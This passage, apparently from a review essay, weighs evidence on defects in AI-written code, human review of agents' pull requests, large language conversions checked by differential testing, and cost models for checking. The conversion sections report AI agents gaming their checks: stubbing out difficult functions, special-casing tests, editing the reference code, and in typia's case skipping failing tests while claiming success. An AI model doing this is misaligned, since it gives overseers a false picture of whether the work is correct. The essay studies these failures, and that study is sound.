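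He and colleagues call this result suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same code as the earlier change. Nearly half of all pull requests had a follow-up fix by their definition, and many of those fixes must have been for something else. That would make a small increase in fixes to the earlier change hard to detect. The paper's p-value implies a margin of error of about two percentage points.

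The count also left out fixes by other people and errors that took more than two weeks to appear. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than any other kind, to about 2.6 times as many per developer. Without the company's list of reported problems, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old errors or new ones that AI had introduced.

### Who reviews agents' work in public projects

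Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only by AI, and 15.9% had some human participation.

In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall rate of human review for agents' pull requests therefore seems to be due more to which projects use agents than to how a given project treats their work.

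Instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Counting every human comment as a review would therefore overestimate how much evaluation the agents' code received.

Review comments are an imperfect record of whether anyone read the code, or how carefully. A maintainer can read every line and merge the change without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed because the records look the same as when nobody read the code. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code before submitting it. The researchers' count of human review includes messages as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which someone can write without reading the code carefully.

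Most of the agent-written changes that projects accept go in without much correction. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) cites a manual analysis by Peralta and colleagues of 717 merged and rejected pull requests by agents. Only 15.4% of the merged ones had needed feedback or further changes from a person. The other 85% may have been fine, or reviewers may have missed their faults.

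These records mostly date from the first half of 2025, so they may not describe how projects review agents' work now.

### Changing AI-assisted code later

Code that works can still be hard for the next developer to understand and change. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code has this problem in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment used AI assistants from late 2024.

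In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Only those who preferred working with AI used it. In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new developers one of the finished programs to extend without AI.

The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes if the first developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to change, but it can't rule out a moderate slowdown. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either. The researchers measured it with a score from CodeScene, which employs the paper's first author.

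The second group started only from valid solutions, so the experiment tested how easy the code was to extend, not how many errors it contained. The experiment also covered just one round of changes to a small program. A system that agents have expanded for a year might be harder to work on, especially if nobody understands it well. Size alone could become a problem. One participant with AI added 10,788 lines in the first phase, while nobody without AI added more than 660.

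### Conflicting counts of defects

Researchers have used public project records to compare how often AI-written and human-written changes turn out to be faulty, and have reached conflicting results.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes made within 30 days of a merged pull request. Of 4,505 pull requests by agents, 22.9% had a later fix that changed at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers and an AI model then judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change, and only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that did. A later fix to the same file is therefore weak evidence of an error in the earlier change. The evidence in He and colleagues' study is weaker still, because they knew only that the later fix was in the same project.

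Over the same period, the researchers found verified fixes for 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of the human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The gap of 1.3 percentage points is within the company study's margin of error, so the two results may not conflict.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues drew on the same public collection of agents' pull requests but found no such disadvantage. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all in Python projects. They searched for later changes whose descriptions used words such as "bug" or "fix", then used a standard algorithm to trace which earlier change had introduced the fault. Agents' pull requests introduced faults about as often as human ones or slightly less often, and most of the differences were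 not statistically significant.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted reverts of individual commits, the units in which developers save changes. The results varied by agent.

| Agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted, same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

They also found that when a person fixed a bug, an AI agent had made the previous change to that file less often than agents' share of all commits would predict. This comparison leaves out bugs that agents fixed, so it could make their code look better than it is if agents usually repair their own mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent had opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests.

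Developers also give agents different work from what they do themselves. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human ones. An agent's mix of work can also look different depending on whether researchers count pull requests or direct commits. New features made up 45% of pull requests by Devin, another coding agent, but only 21% of the commits it made directly. Small repairs and complex new features carry different risks, so a difference in error rates may come from the tasks rather than from who did them.

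Similarly, if two authors make equally many mistakes per line, the one who submits larger changes will have more pull requests that contain mistakes. At the company that doubled its output, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

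Researchers also can't always tell whether AI wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one set of records, but searching for its official account, a common method, found only 3.3% of them. A study that misses AI-written changes may count them as human, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 4% of AI-written changes and 2% of human ones need fixing, but a third of the changes in the "human" group are really AI-written. That group's rate would appear to be 2.7%, so AI-written changes would look 1.5 times as likely to need fixing as human ones, when they are actually twice as likely.

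All of these counts depend on someone noticing the error. If a change makes a program crash at startup, engineers may revert it within the hour, but the rounding error in the averaging function could go unnoticed for years. If people read less of the code, they may also find fewer of its errors, so a steady rate of fixes could mean either that the code is as good as before or that more of its errors remain undiscovered.

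Automatic scanners can find some faults before anyone reports them. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) scanned 675 security-related pull requests written by AI agents and found that 15.4% added at least one new warning. About a tenth of the warnings concerned path traversal, the weakness that lets a path such as `/safedir/../private.txt` pass a check on the folder name. But a warning is not a confirmed defect, and the researchers did not scan human-written changes for comparison. Such scanners also look for known risky patterns, so they would not detect that a program rounds refunds the wrong way.

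## Case reports of whole programs converted with an automatic check

When engineers convert a program to another language, they can check for errors automatically, because the old program gives the expected output for any input. Developers now use AI agents to convert programs of 100,000 lines or more with this kind of check, and some have described what they checked and what went wrong.

### How the comparison works

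Differential testing with an AI model usually follows six steps. Here they are for the averaging function, translated from Java to Python:

1. **Choose inputs.** Engineers can record real ones or have a script generate them, including zero, negative numbers and extreme values. *BabelCoder*, a translation system, generates inputs from the original program, so a bug in the translation can't influence them.
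2. **Run both programs.** If they use random numbers or the time of day, both need the same ones.
3. **Compare the outputs.** For −4 and −3, the Java version returns −3 and the Python version, `(a + b) // 2`, returns −4.
4. **Return the difference to the model.** The model might change the line to `int((a + b) / 2)`, which rounds toward zero as Java does.
5. **Repeat with new inputs.** A repair can introduce another fault. Python's `/` produces a number with only about 16 accurate digits. If the Java function averaged 64-bit integers, the repaired version would give 9,007,199,254,740,992 as the average of 9,007,199,254,740,993 and itself.
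6. **Decide which differences matter.** People have to decide, for example, whether to keep the negative average that Java returns for 2,000,000,000 twice.

*BabelCoder* (2025) tests each repair on a newly generated batch of inputs. The comparison can also be faulty, so in a guide to large code migrations, Anthropic recommends first running it on deliberately broken code to confirm that it reports a failure.

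### Four conversions

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes the conversion of part of LibJS, the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine. A programmer who blogs as vjeux converted Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator, as a holiday project. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger, one of the company's managers, converted an internal tool. All four conversions used Claude, and Kling's also used OpenAI's Codex.

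| Program | Languages | Size | Time | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | 19, since fixed |
| LibJS (part) | C++ to Rust | about 25,000 lines of Rust | about 2 weeks | none in 65,359 tests |
| Pokémon Showdown | JavaScript to Rust | about 100,000 lines of Rust | 4 weeks | 80 in 2.4 million battles |
| Internal tool | Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | a weekend | none in 7 scenarios |

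Sumner puts the AI cost of converting Bun at about $165,000 and thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand. Kling estimates that his own conversion would have taken several months by hand. Nobody did either conversion by hand for comparison.

The four checks differed greatly in strength. Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, which could run unchanged against both versions. On Linux, it made about 1.4 million checks. In the first full run of the Rust version, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still failed. Sumner merged the Rust version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

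LibJS first turns JavaScript into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the engine to carry out. Kling required the C++ and Rust versions to produce identical bytecode. This is stricter than comparing final results, because different bytecode can produce the same result. However, this comparison would not find bugs in the C++ version, since the Rust version had to reproduce them. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once, which tested them on code that nobody had written as a test. By the end of February 2026, Ladybird had turned the Rust version on by default.

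For Pokémon Showdown, vjeux gave the original and converted programs the same teams, moves and random numbers, then compared the battles step by step. He started with 100 battles and worked up to 2.4 million, while Claude fixed about one problem every 20 minutes for three weeks. The remaining 80 differences amount to one in 30,000 battles. A test of 10,000 random battles would miss faults that rare about 72% of the time (e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72). Since vjeux used the same battles to find faults and to count them, the two programs may differ more often on new battles.

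Krieger used a much smaller check, a script that ran seven realistic tasks in the old and new tools and compared the results. Once all seven matched, Claude wrote broader tests and ran them for four nights, which revealed small problems that the seven tasks had missed. The guide doesn't include the number of errors users found later.

### What Bun's tests missed

Most of Bun's 19 known regressions (things that worked before the conversion and broke after it) came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The averaging function has the same kind of fault.

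In Zig, `assert` always evaluates the expression in its brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!` evaluates it only in the version developers use for debugging, not in the version users install. One of these expressions also registered a file for live updates, so the updates worked for developers but broke in some cases for users.

Another regression combined a new error with an old one. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the model had left the block size at a temporary value of 64 instead of a much larger one. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. It also exposed an off-by-one error that the model had copied from the Zig code. Comparing the two programs on ordinary projects would not have revealed the copied error, because neither program would have reached it.

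Matching outputs are also weak evidence of security. After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with random inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. A changelog summary, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security problems the team patched in the week of the merge, but does not specify whether they came from the conversion or the original.

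About 4% of the new code is in sections marked `unsafe`, where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in production, found in its own tests that the Rust version behaved better than the previous release, but wrote that the unsafe code still needed auditing.

An output comparison can also miss errors that depend on timing, because they may appear only when two events happen in an unusual order. One of Bun's AI reviewers caught such an error before the merge, in code that would have freed memory another library was still waiting to use. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) reports that AI review also caught errors of this kind that unit tests alone would not have found.

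Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, partly through separate work after the merge. Both these fixes and the 19 regressions matter to someone deciding whether to switch, but the counts don't show how serious each bug was.

### The work left for people

All of these developers guided or checked the translation. Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for converting Zig patterns into Rust, then tried them on three files before the full 1,448. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and read a lot of the code alongside the original. When Claude started making files compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and the problem stopped within hours.

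Kling chose what to convert and in what order, using hundreds of short prompts. In vjeux's project, Claude repeatedly wrote "simplified" versions of complicated functions and added special cases to make particular tests pass. Although vjeux had never written Rust, his general experience helped him recognize these shortcuts and tell Claude how to correct them.

Claude also occasionally edited the original JavaScript, which appeared as a reference in comments next to the Rust code, when the two disagreed. An agent that can change the original or the tests can make a check pass without making the translation correct, so engineers need to prevent it from editing either.

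### Rebuilding games from finished programs

Video game hobbyists use an even stricter comparison. A player normally receives only machine code, the instructions the processor carries out. In *decompilation*, programmers work backwards from the machine code to write source code that people can read and change. Many projects compile this source with the original compiler and compare the result with the game byte by byte, aiming for an exact match.

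If every byte matches, the rebuilt game behaves the same as the original on every input, including its timing and bugs, so nobody has to play it to check. But the source may still be hard to read, because compiling removes most names and all comments. The guarantee also no longer holds once someone changes the code to run on a newer machine.

This kind of goal suits an AI agent because it can keep trying until the bytes match. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI now easily does work that used to be extremely slow and difficult. The article covers the closure of decomp.dev, a site that tracked volunteers' progress. The site's operator, Luke Street, blamed low-effort AI contributions and people copying existing projects (Adam, 2026, *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*). Even when an automatic check shows that code matches, other programmers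 may not want to work with it.

### When the check approves a wrong translation

Researchers who build translation systems usually report the share of translations that pass their own checks. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, tested the published translations from 11 such systems on new inputs. He ignored differences from the original program on inputs for which C doesn't define what the program should do.

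All 11 systems had published wrong translations. Hassnain found 160 separate faults, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had passed 86 faulty translations. For 81 of those, the check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would expose the fault.

| Fault in the Rust version | Why the tests or check missed it |
|---|---|
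| Calculates *n*² instead of *n*(2*n* − 1) | A mistake in the test code meant the comparison never ran |
| A compressor produces nothing for an empty file | A million random inputs all had at least 10 characters |
| Adds the whole word "hello" when asked to add only its first letter | No test called the function |
| A function in a poker program returns "true" for every card | The test printed a failure, but the check read only a code that signaled success |
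| Compressed files begin with 5,000 unwanted zero bytes | The check repaired the files before comparing them |

In the first example, fixing the test code might not have been enough to reveal the translation error. The test drew only 0 and 1 as inputs for the original program, and both formulas give the same answers for those numbers. At *n* = 3, the original returns 15 and the translation returns 9.

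Hassnain also planted errors in translations to test his own tests, which caught from 20% of them for one system to 91% for another, so there are probably more faults than he found. In 12 cases, the Rust version differed from the original C program because it followed a bug fix or a recorded expected result that the C program did not, which is not a mistake in the usual sense. Some of the systems date from 2024 and used older models, so these results are better evidence about weak checks than about how often current models make mistakes.

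Tests also become less informative if an agent keeps repairing the code until it passes them. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* by hiding a second set of tests from their agents. The team converted six interpreters (programs that run code written in a particular language), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. Every translation passed all the visible tests, but only 62% to 92% of the hidden ones.

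Each conversion took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. People stepped in 1 to 11 times, for about five minutes each time. Most of the translated programs were slower than the originals, typically taking 1.28 to 1.51 times as long to run. Comparing outputs alone would not reveal this slowdown.

To check security, the researchers put 20 known vulnerabilities back into one of the C programs before translating it. The memory errors among them disappeared in the Rust version, so in this case it helped that the translation was less faithful to the original.

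*MockingBird* (2025) describes two further difficulties with large projects. One wrong function can make all the functions that depend on it fail their tests, even if they are correct. If the model also translates the tests, they may contain the same mistakes as the code. *MockingBird* avoids translating tests and checks each function separately, using stand-ins for the other functions it calls.

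Passing an excellent test suite may not be enough to recommend a program to others. In *My answers to the questions I posed about porting open source code*, Willison (2026) describes converting a library for reading web pages from Python to JavaScript in a few hours. The result passed 9,200 existing tests, but he labels AI-written libraries that he hasn't fully reviewed as "alpha", an early trial version, until he has used them enough in real products to stake his reputation on them.

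### Proving that two programs agree

A proof can cover every possible input without running the programs on each one. Take the averaging function, let *s* be the sum of the two numbers, and assume that it is small enough not to wrap around:

- If *s* is even, Java and Python both return exactly *s*/2.
- If *s* is positive and odd, both return (*s* − 1)/2.
- If *s* is negative and odd, Java returns (*s* + 1)/2 and Python returns (*s* − 1)/2.

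The proof fails in the last case, and any sum in that case, such as −7, is a counterexample. If the third pair of formulas had matched, the three-line proof would have covered trillions of inputs.

Real programs use loops and memory, so their proofs are much longer. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, used AI agents to write such proofs. Their tool compiles the C and Rust programs into the same lower-level language, so that one set of mathematical rules applies to both. An agent then tries to prove that the Rust program does only what the C program could have done. For a loop, it looks for a statement that is true before every repetition in both programs, and proves that each repetition keeps it true. Separate software checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning.

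The researchers tried this on 519 AI translations of C programs, which averaged 13 lines. The tool proved 486 correct, reported a counterexample for 26 and failed on the other 7. Only 3 of those 26 translations were wrong. The other counterexamples mostly involved numbers so large that C doesn't define the result.

One of the three wrong translations failed only for text more than four billion characters long. The C program stored the length in a variable too small to hold it and processed only the first few characters, while the Rust program crashed. Engineers are unlikely to try text that long in ordinary testing. The other two translations differed from the C programs only when the computer ran out of memory, which some users might accept.

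The programs took an average of 23 minutes and cost $2.91 each, though the hardest took more than five hours and $44. The researchers also proved the reading and writing functions of a 312-line image library correct, which took 12.6 hours for reading and 7.0 for writing. That is almost four minutes per line, about twice the time for the short programs. At that rate, one agent would need nearly four years for a program the size of Bun, even if the tool could handle everything in it. Many agents could share the work, but proving a program that size correct would still take far more work than running its tests.

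Cost is less of an obstacle for small programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes using AI to prove that short Rust programs met their specifications, typically for $1.20 and in about three minutes per proof. These proofs don't require an older program, but they depend on the specification being right.

A system can also use proofs to decide which translations to accept. *Heimdall* (2026) does this for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the core of the Linux operating system. Of the 34 C-to-Rust systems Hassnain surveyed, only Heimdall's developers reported testing their check on translations they knew were wrong.

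Even a correct proof doesn't cover speed unless the mathematical rules include it. The proof also relies on descriptions of the language and its libraries, and those descriptions could contain errors. If the original program gives customers the wrong refund, a new version proved to behave identically will give them the same wrong refund.

### Conversions that failed

People seldom write about conversions they abandoned, but typia's *ai deleted my tests and said all tests pass* describes three failed attempts to convert the TypeScript library to Go. The author had about 80,000 lines of tests for an agent to work through overnight. In one attempt, the agent replaced typia with a different library, then changed the automatic checks to skip the tests that library couldn't pass. The fourth attempt worked, after the author had converted one file by hand as an example.

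If the author had given up after three nights, there might have been no article. Anthropic's guide says the worst outcome of a conversion is now having to delete the work and try again, and Krieger threw away two complete attempts before keeping the third. Because developers can start over, a failed conversion does them less harm, but it is also easy to leave out of the record.

People who publish successes may also have reasons to emphasize them. Anthropic sells Claude and owns Bun, as Sumner discloses. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes the company's own project, in which agents replaced 86 services totaling about 500,000 lines in about two weeks. It credits a test suite that ran against both the old and new systems. These accounts show that large conversions can work when developers have a good way to compare the results, but they don't show what share of attempts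 succeed.

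## When a tool that errs is worth using

A tool that makes mistakes can still be worth using if generating, checking and repairing its code takes less work than writing the code by hand. The comparison has to include the harm from errors that nobody catches, which also occur in handwritten code.

### A cost model

Suppose an engineer needs one function and can either write it or have an AI model draft it. The values below are invented, and work is measured in minutes.

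| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Generating the draft | 1 |
| *v* | Checking the draft | 10 |
| *p* | Chance that the draft is right | 0.8 |
| *d* | Detection rate of the check | 0.7 |
| *f* | Fixing an error that the check finds | 15 |
| *w* | Writing and testing the function by hand | 40 |
| *q* | Chance that the finished handwritten function hides an error | 0.03 |
| *L* | Loss from an escaped error | varies |

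The average cost of each method is:

- With the tool = *g* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[*d*·*f* + (1 − *d*)·*L*]
- By hand = *w* + *q*·*L*

The engineer spends 11 minutes generating and checking each draft, and one draft in five is wrong. The check catches 70% of the wrong drafts, which take 15 minutes each to fix. The other 30% escape and later take *L* minutes each to deal with. With these values, the expected time per function is 13.1 + 0.06*L* minutes with the tool and 40 + 0.03*L* minutes by hand. The tool saves about 27 minutes per function before counting the time spent on escaped errors, but it lets through twice as many of them.

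| Loss from an escaped error | With the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 31.1 | 49 |
| 897 minutes | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 3,000 minutes | 193.1 | 130 |

An engineer could therefore reasonably use AI to generate an averaging function for an internal chart, where an error would waste someone's afternoon, but write the same function by hand for a billing system.

If the detection rate rises to 90% and checking takes no longer, the tool costs 13.7 + 0.02*L*. It is then cheaper than writing the code by hand, however large the loss, because only 2% of its functions contain an undetected error, compared with 3% of handwritten ones. The two error rates are equal at a detection rate of 85% (1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.2).

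Few of the checks that researchers have measured catch 85% of errors. People fixed 39% of the hidden errors in the gym functions, and the best AI reviewer caught 55% of the wrong Django fixes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of several models found only 56.7% of the planted errors. These experiments used errors that had passed earlier tests or that researchers had planted, so everyday rates may differ. An engineer who can compare a translated program's output with the original's on a million inputs may well catch more than 85%.

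### How much checking is worth paying for

Better checking usually takes longer. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% saves an average of 119 minutes per function when a missed error takes 3,000 minutes to deal with, but only 11 when it takes 300. An engineer could reasonably spend another hour checking in the first case, but no more than a few extra minutes in the second.

Sometimes no check is worth the time. Accepting every draft unread takes 1 + 0.2*L* minutes on average, which is less than with the ten-minute check if an escaped error wastes less than about 86 minutes. This supports the developers who said they checked less carefully when building a prototype that nobody would depend on, as long as nobody later does.

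A long check can also cancel out the time the tool saves. When the loss is 300 minutes, the tool saves time over writing the code by hand only if checking takes less than about 28 minutes.

### What the formula leaves out

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a rule for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on the expected value of each option. The calculation uses the rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how often failures occur.

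The formula above leaves out false alarms. Including them adds *p*·*a*·*c*, where *a* is the false alarm rate and *c* is the time an engineer spends investigating a correct draft. If *a* is 10% and *c* is 15 minutes, false alarms add 1.2 minutes per function. If *a* is 58%, the rate at which one AI reviewer rejected changes that had no planted defects, they add 7 minutes. Neither amount would change the choice when the loss is 300 minutes.

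The formula also treats errors as independent, but a model may repeat the same mistake in 50 functions. The average cost could be the same as for 50 unrelated errors, but a company that can handle one wrong bill a week may not be able to handle 50 on the same day.

Human programmers also make the same errors as each other. The missile-interceptor experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated with coding agents originally used 27 students from two universities, who each wrote the program without communicating with the others. Their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

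The third omission is the engineer's attention, which may fall as the tool improves. Suppose a new model gets 95% of functions right, but the engineer reads its drafts less closely and catches only 30% of the errors. The table shows the resulting times if an escaped error adds 3,000 minutes.

| | Functions with an escaped error | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, detection rate 70% | 6% | 193.1 |
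| New model, detection rate 70% | 1.5% | 56.5 |
| New model, detection rate 30% | 3.5% | 116.2 |
| By hand | 3% | 130 |

Even with the less careful check, using the new model is cheaper than using the old one or writing the code by hand. But the engineer loses about 44% of the improvement, and slightly more errors go undetected than with handwritten code.

Studies of people searching images for rare objects suggest such a fall is plausible. Untrained people may miss an object 40% of the time or more when at most one image in ten contains it, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer items in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Their false alarms fall along with their detection rate, so they seem to become less willing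 to report anything.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare objects, including working in pairs and forcing slower answers. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which the object was common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. A software team could try something similar by planting errors in some changes and telling reviewers which errors they missed. Code reviewers have an advantage over baggage screeners because they can run what they are inspecting.

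Using a more error-prone tool does not solve the problem of people overlooking its errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

Some costs don't come from any single function. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists nine, including repeated builds, security scans, rework and production failures, and notes that a cheaper model can raise the total if it needs more retries or gives reviewers more to correct. *ACEM* (2026) notes that studies of coding speed don't account for the long-term cost of maintaining AI-written code.

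### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be before it helps. A diagnostic aid tells a person whether something is present, such as a weapon in a bag or two aircraft on course to collide. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to how often the aid was right. The line crossed zero, the point where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70%, with a confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

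Rein and colleagues did a similar analysis of 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They put the crossing point at 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore rough, even for diagnostic aids.

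The standard for judging a diagnostic aid doesn't carry over to code generators, because they do a different job. People using a diagnostic aid still have all the original information and can detect the problem themselves. If both answers are equally common, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, but a code generator that is right half the time has still written half of the functions correctly.

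In the cost model, the minimum reliability depends on what an escaped error costs.

| Loss from an escaped error | Share of drafts that must be right for the tool to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | any |
| 300 minutes | 62% |
| 3,000 minutes | 87% |

The first row depends on a wrong draft taking only 15 minutes to fix, which is optimistic for a tool that is usually wrong.

A tool's measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts. The software scored above their threshold if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the threshold if they counted none of them. A code translator's score would similarly rise if its test set contained many trivial functions.

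Two aids with the same reliability can also affect people differently. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports experiments in which pilots complied less with a cockpit alert when it gave more false alarms, but did better at the flying task they were doing at the same time. The paper also cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. Knowing the minimum reliability is therefore not enough, because people may not notice that their tool has fallen below it.

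### Colleagues make mistakes too

Many of the IBM engineers compared the translator to a colleague, whose code they would also review and test. The comparison is fair in one respect, since *q* is never zero. A team applies a double standard if it rejects a tool for letting through 2% of errors while its own engineers let through 3%.

But people may not check an AI tool's work as they would a colleague's. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with 19 students who had programming experience, of whom twelve worked in pairs and seven worked with GitHub Copilot. The Copilot users were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them, while the human pairs asked more critical questions. The groups were very small, and a partner who is there to answer invites more questions than a suggested line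 of code does. Still, the comparison with a colleague justifies using the tool only if the engineer actually reviews its code.

### Checking can take less time than writing

Checking a function can be much faster than writing it, especially if a program can compare its outputs with the expected ones. An engineer translating existing code into another language may already have everything needed for that comparison, because the original code can supply the expected outputs. New code with no tests and a vague specification may take as long to check as to write.

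Engineers may also misjudge how long they spend. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a programmer's blog post, proposes a simpler test of whether AI is worth using:

- Fraction = (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) ÷ (*P*·*H*)

*W* is the time to write a prompt, *I* the time the model takes to answer, *C* the time to check the answer, and *E* the price of the answer converted into working time. *P* is the chance that an answer is good enough, and *H* is the time a person would need without AI. A result above 1 means the tool wastes time. In the post's example, a task that would take a person 45 minutes without AI needs five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking per attempt. The fraction is 0.49 if the tool needs two attempts on average, 0.98 if it needs four and 1.22 if it needs five.

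This formula assumes that the check catches every error, so it suits cases where a mistake is obvious. More usefully, the post argues that people will estimate *C* too low and *P* too high, because they tend to forget ten minutes wasted on a useless answer but remember an answer that saved four hours. The post gives no measurements, but METR's first trial fits this account, since developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. An engineer using either formula should time the checks instead of relying on memory.

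### A partly correct draft can help

In the cost model, every draft is either right or wrong, but a wrong draft may need only one line changed. In the 2022 translation experiment, engineers translated more methods correctly when they started from drafts full of errors than when they started from scratch.

A bad draft need not take much more time than no draft, because the engineer can delete it. If every error the check finds leads to a 40-minute rewrite instead of a 15-minute fix, the average time with the tool, at a loss of 300 minutes, rises only from 31.1 to 34.6 minutes, still well below 49.

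That limit works only if the engineer gives up early enough. One developer in Amazon's sessions spent the whole session trying to fix errors that came from a made-up change. Setting a time limit before starting, as *The Futzing Fraction* suggests, would help keep the time lost on a bad draft close to the time it takes to start again.

### Compilers don't need checking

Engineers rarely inspect a compiler's output because compilers very rarely introduce faults. Someone could argue that a translator should meet the same standard before anyone relies on it.

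That is the right standard for a translation that nobody will check, but it is hard to meet. If a model gets each function right 99.9% of the time, a program of 1,000 functions has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). People can read, test and correct the source code an AI translator produces, so the standard should apply to the whole process, including the checks.

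When an automatic check finds an error, it can make the model try again. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates how much work this takes for a task with *n* steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *ε*. If a check takes *c* times as much work as an attempt and catches every error, the task takes the work of *n*(1 + *c*) ÷ (1 − *ε*) attempts on average. Ten steps with a 20% error rate would take the work of 25 attempts on average if each check took as much work as an attempt, and the result would contain no errors.

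An imperfect check changes this a lot. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. About 7% of the accepted steps are then wrong (0.06 ÷ 0.86), and a ten-step task has about an even chance of containing an error (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). More retries wouldn't help, because the model retries a step only when the check rejects it.

People can stop errors from building up by checking partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculated when to check in tasks such as online shopping and image editing. If each step was right 70% of the time or less, checking after nearly every step was fastest.

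### Plausible errors are hard to see

An engineer who writes code by hand has to understand the problem, but someone can approve AI-written code without understanding it. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers then have to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. He cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

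Spinellis also argues that human errors have many causes, such as slips, overload and misread specifications, so a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer may notice them. Language models, by contrast, produce likely sequences of tokens, so their faulty code tends to look right.

The experiment with gym functions gives the first argument some support, since most people who failed to fix a hidden error were confident in the code. The second argument is more speculative. Human programmers also write plausible mistakes, including the `//` that specialists presented as a correct translation.

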